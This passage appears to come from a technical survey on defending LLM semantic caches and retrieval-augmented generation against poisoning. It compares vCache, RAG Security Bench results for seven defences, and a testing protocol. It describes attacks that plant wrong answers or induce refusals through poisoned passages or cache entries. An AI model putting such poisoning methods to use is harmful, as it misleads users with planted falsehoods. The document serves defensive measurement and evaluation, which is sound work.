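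Other tests have given much better results at lower thresholds. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) reports that over 97% of hits were correct at a threshold of 0.8 on its own validation data. Both the questions and the embedding model probably contribute to the difference. *MeanCache* (2024) likewise finds that the best threshold depends on the model, so an operator shouldn't copy one from someone else's system.

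Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, go further and learn a separate rule for each stored prompt. They model the probability that its answer is correct for a query with similarity s as

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

where t is the similarity at which the probability reaches one half and γ sets how steeply it rises. Whenever the cache calls the LLM, it compares the fresh answer with the stored answer of the nearest key, and the result becomes a new data point for that key's curve.

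The operator chooses a maximum error rate δ. If the cache calls the LLM with probability e and otherwise reuses an answer that is correct with probability p, the user gets a correct answer with probability e + (1 − e)p. Keeping this at 1 − δ or above requires

e ≥ (1 − δ − p) / (1 − p)

If the error limit is 2% and a stored answer has a 95% chance of being correct, vCache has to call the LLM at least 60% of the time. Once that chance reaches 98%, it can always reuse the answer. Because vCache estimates the chance from a small number of data points, it uses a pessimistic value.

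Schroeder and colleagues report that vCache gets up to 12.5 times as many hits as caches with a fixed threshold, and has error rates up to 26 times lower. In a later test, Cui and colleagues found that vCache stayed within its error limit in 14 of 15 combinations of query stream and limit, and exceeded it by 43% in the worst case. But vCache is cautious. On three streams in random order, it made only 12% to 55% of the errors it was allowed, partly because it never reuses an answer until that entry has four data points of its own.

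The guarantee assumes that prompts arrive independently from one fixed distribution and that the curve has the right shape. An attacker who deliberately chooses prompts violates the first assumption. Requiring four data points might provide some accidental protection, because comparisons with honest users' fresh answers would expose a planted answer. But an attacker might be able to supply favourable data points too, and Schroeder and colleagues tested only ordinary traffic.

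A correct answer here also means one that agrees with the LLM. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tests a re-implementation of vCache on tasks that its LLM usually got wrong, and 62% to 92% of the cache hits were incorrect when judged against the true answers. The limit controls the errors that caching adds, but not the LLM's own errors.

### A hundred poisoned matches in a million

The table refines the earlier example of a million cache matches, 100 of them poisoned, using the block rates measured for Deletion Gain with the Answer Check on CAP. At a 5% false positive rate, only about one rejection in 600 is an attack.

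| False-positive rate | Poisoned matches stopped | Good matches rejected | Good matches rejected per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82 | 49,995 | 610 |
| 1% | 58 | 9,999 | 173 |

Moving from 1% to 5% stops 24 more attacks but rejects about 40,000 more good matches, or roughly 1,660 for each extra attack stopped. This is the number to consider when choosing between the two settings, since the average of 610 doesn't isolate the effect of the change.

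In a cache, each rejection costs only another LLM call. At one cent a call, 50,000 rejections cost $500, or about $6 for each poisoned answer stopped. That is worth paying when the answer might have contained a wrong dose, but it is poor value if attacks are rare and the cache holds only film trivia.

The same numbers are much worse if a person has to review each alert, which would take about 835 hours at one minute each. In a contest or a conference, every false alarm also casts suspicion on an honest person, so the operator needs either a far lower false-positive rate or a milder response than rejection, such as a second automatic check.

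Ordinary errors can also far outnumber those caused by attacks. At a threshold of 0.90, about 84.2% of cache hits on LMArena were invalid without any attacker. An attacker can choose the most harmful wrong answer, so an attack can do more damage than an ordinary error, but a cache this inaccurate needs a better matching rule before protection from poisoning.

### Why block rates don't multiply

A second check helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first, and multiplying the two miss rates ignores this. The correct calculation is

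share that passes both = share that passes A × share of those that also passes B

The second factor is B's miss rate on the attacks that A missed. It equals B's overall miss rate only if those attacks are no more likely than others to get past B.

Multiplying two checks' miss rates gives the share of attacks that pass both only if the checks miss attacks independently, and a mix of easy and hard attacks is enough to break that condition. Suppose half of the attacks are gibberish that both checks always catch, and the other half are fluent texts that each check misses 40% of the time. Each check then misses 20% of all attacks. Even if their mistakes on the fluent texts are unrelated, 16% of those texts pass both checks. That is 8% of all attacks, twice the 4% predicted by multiplying the overall miss rates.

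Deletion Gain with the Answer Check misses 18.0% of CAP entries, and the DeepSeek judge misses 27.7%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 5.0% of entries, but the actual share could be anywhere from zero to 18.0% given these rates alone.

Combined totals also don't show how much the models' mistakes overlap. A higher cosine threshold on one embedding model blocks 24.0% of CAP at 5% false positives, so three independent checks of that quality would block 56%. The three-model check blocks only 31.3%, but it has to keep its combined false-positive rate at 5%, while the 56% estimate allows each check 5%. At a 2% rate, the single threshold blocks 12.3%, and three independent checks of that quality would block about 33%, close to the three-model check's result. To settle the question, the researchers would have to record which entries each model misses.

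Without such a count, an operator can get a conservative estimate by adding error rates. Tramèr does this for a detector that rejects 20% of legitimate inputs, misses 19% of attacks and mislabels 5% of ordinary inputs. The sum is 44%, so the system handles at least 56% of cases correctly. The true share may be higher because adding the rates counts overlapping errors twice. But the estimate is unreliable if the rates were measured with weak attacks.

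### Seven defences on one benchmark

Tests by different research groups are hard to compare, so a benchmark that runs the same attacks against several defences is valuable. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAG Security Bench, which runs 13 attacks against seven defences for LLMs that answer from search results. The researchers used Contriever to find the top five passages by cosine similarity and GPT-4o-mini to answer, with 100 target questions for each type of attack.

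The table shows percentages for Natural Questions, averaged from the reported results. Seven of the attacks plant a particular wrong answer, and three are designed to make the LLM refuse to answer.

| Defence | Success of wrong-answer attacks | Success of refusal attacks | Correct answers under wrong-answer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 77 | 14 |
| Paraphrasing | 79 | 80 | 12 |
| Perplexity filter | 78 | 79 | 14 |
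| Vector-length filter | 78 | 78 | 14 |
| AstuteRAG | 52 | 3 | 40 |
| InstructRAG | 50 | 2 | 45 |
| RobustRAG | 27 | 25 | 43 |
| TrustRAG | 4 | 1 | 71 |

Neither simple filter helped. The perplexity filter failed even though some of the attacks optimise tokens. The vector-length filter had little to detect, because cosine search gives attackers no reason to lengthen their vectors. AstuteRAG and InstructRAG, which change how the LLM handles the passages, nearly eliminated refusals but still let about half of the wrong answers through. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with such changes, did best by a wide margin.

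TrustRAG also reduces the share of correct answers. Phantom, one of the remaining three attacks, had a success rate of zero both without a defence and against TrustRAG, so its results show roughly how TrustRAG affects answers when there is no successful attack to stop. In that test, the share of correct answers fell from 99% without a defence to 82% with TrustRAG. Zhang, Xin and colleagues consider even TrustRAG's protection limited. They also ran the same published attacks against every defence, so TrustRAG's 4% doesn't apply to an attacker who prepares for it specifically.

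Adding more correct passages to the collection was an effective defence in itself. Most Natural Questions queries originally retrieved only one passage with the correct answer. A large expansion cut the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 3%. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AK, the strongest attack on the expanded collection, fell from 88% to 20%. An operator can do this for common questions but will rarely find several good passages about an obscure one.

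### A test protocol

Operators should start with honest traffic from their own system and fix the false-positive rate before comparing block rates. Estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 honest matches, far more than the 499 per collection in the common test set. The sample should include polite phrases, typing mistakes and anything else that real users write. Operators should use half of the data to set the cut-off and the other half to check it, keeping all paraphrases of a question in the same half. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the safeguard handles questions that were already used to set the cut-off.

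A threshold can also go out of date. Cui and colleagues set one on the first 10% of a stream in which subjects arrived one after another, then left it unchanged. By the end, the error rate was more than 11 times the limit. Testing on later traffic would reveal this problem, as long as the data isn't shuffled first.

The attacks should include both nonsense and fluent text, with separate results for each, because a combined block rate depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. At a 5% false positive rate, key salting blocks all of the KCA entries and 37.5% of the CAP entries. Its combined block rate would be 94% on a test set with nine KCA entries for every CAP entry, and 44% if that ratio were reversed.

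Tests should use adaptive attackers who know the method and its cut-offs, see its scores and get several attempts. With several attempts, the result depends heavily on how successes are counted. In the guided-rewriting test of Deletion Gain, the attacker wrote 12 keys per question. The defence blocked 80.7% of the keys that matched the target question, but it blocked every matching key for only 33.0% of the questions. The attack still succeeded only 2.5% of the time because few of the accepted keys planted the wrong answer. A report should give all three numbers and the number of attempts allowed. If the success rate is still rising when the test ends, the attacker should get more rounds.

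The main result of a test should be the harm to users, measured over all attempts. This requires a way to identify harmful answers, and exact string matching misses reworded falsehoods. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used an LLM to classify answers and compared its labels for 504 of them with those of two other models. Agreement was high, at 0.892 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test should also measure how much the defence worsens the service for honest users. When the researchers replayed a mixed stream through a working cache, their defence removed every poisoned answer, but the share of queries served from the cache fell from 100% to 92.6%.

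Latency belongs in the same test, because a slow check can cancel the benefit of caching. If an LLM call takes time T, the check takes time c and the safeguard rejects a share f of honest matches, the average time saved per honest match is roughly

T − c − f × T

If a model call takes 1.3 seconds, the check takes almost no time and the false positive rate is 5%, the cache still saves about 1.2 seconds. If a judge takes 4.4 seconds, using the cache is slower than having none. Running the judge in the background is one way to avoid this delay. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes a system called Krites that does this and reuses an answer for later queries once the judge has approved it. However, Krites sets no limit on errors itself, and in tests by Cui and colleagues it stayed within the chosen limit in only six of 15 cases.

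Testing can continue after launch. Cui and colleagues describe a random audit in which the cache sends a share φ of its would-be hits to the LLM anyway and compares the answers. If A of these audited hits had a wrong stored answer, the estimated number of wrong answers that users received is

A × (1 − φ) / φ

If a 5% audit finds three wrong answers, the estimate is 57. Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average, whatever the order of the queries, provided each choice to audit is random and independent of the past. The estimate needs no assumption about similarity scores, and an attacker who can't predict the audits can't avoid them. But a small audit easily misses a narrow attack. If a poisoned answer comes up ten times, a 5% audit has only a 40% chance of checking it at all. The operator should therefore audit sensitive subjects, such as medicine or payments, more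 often.
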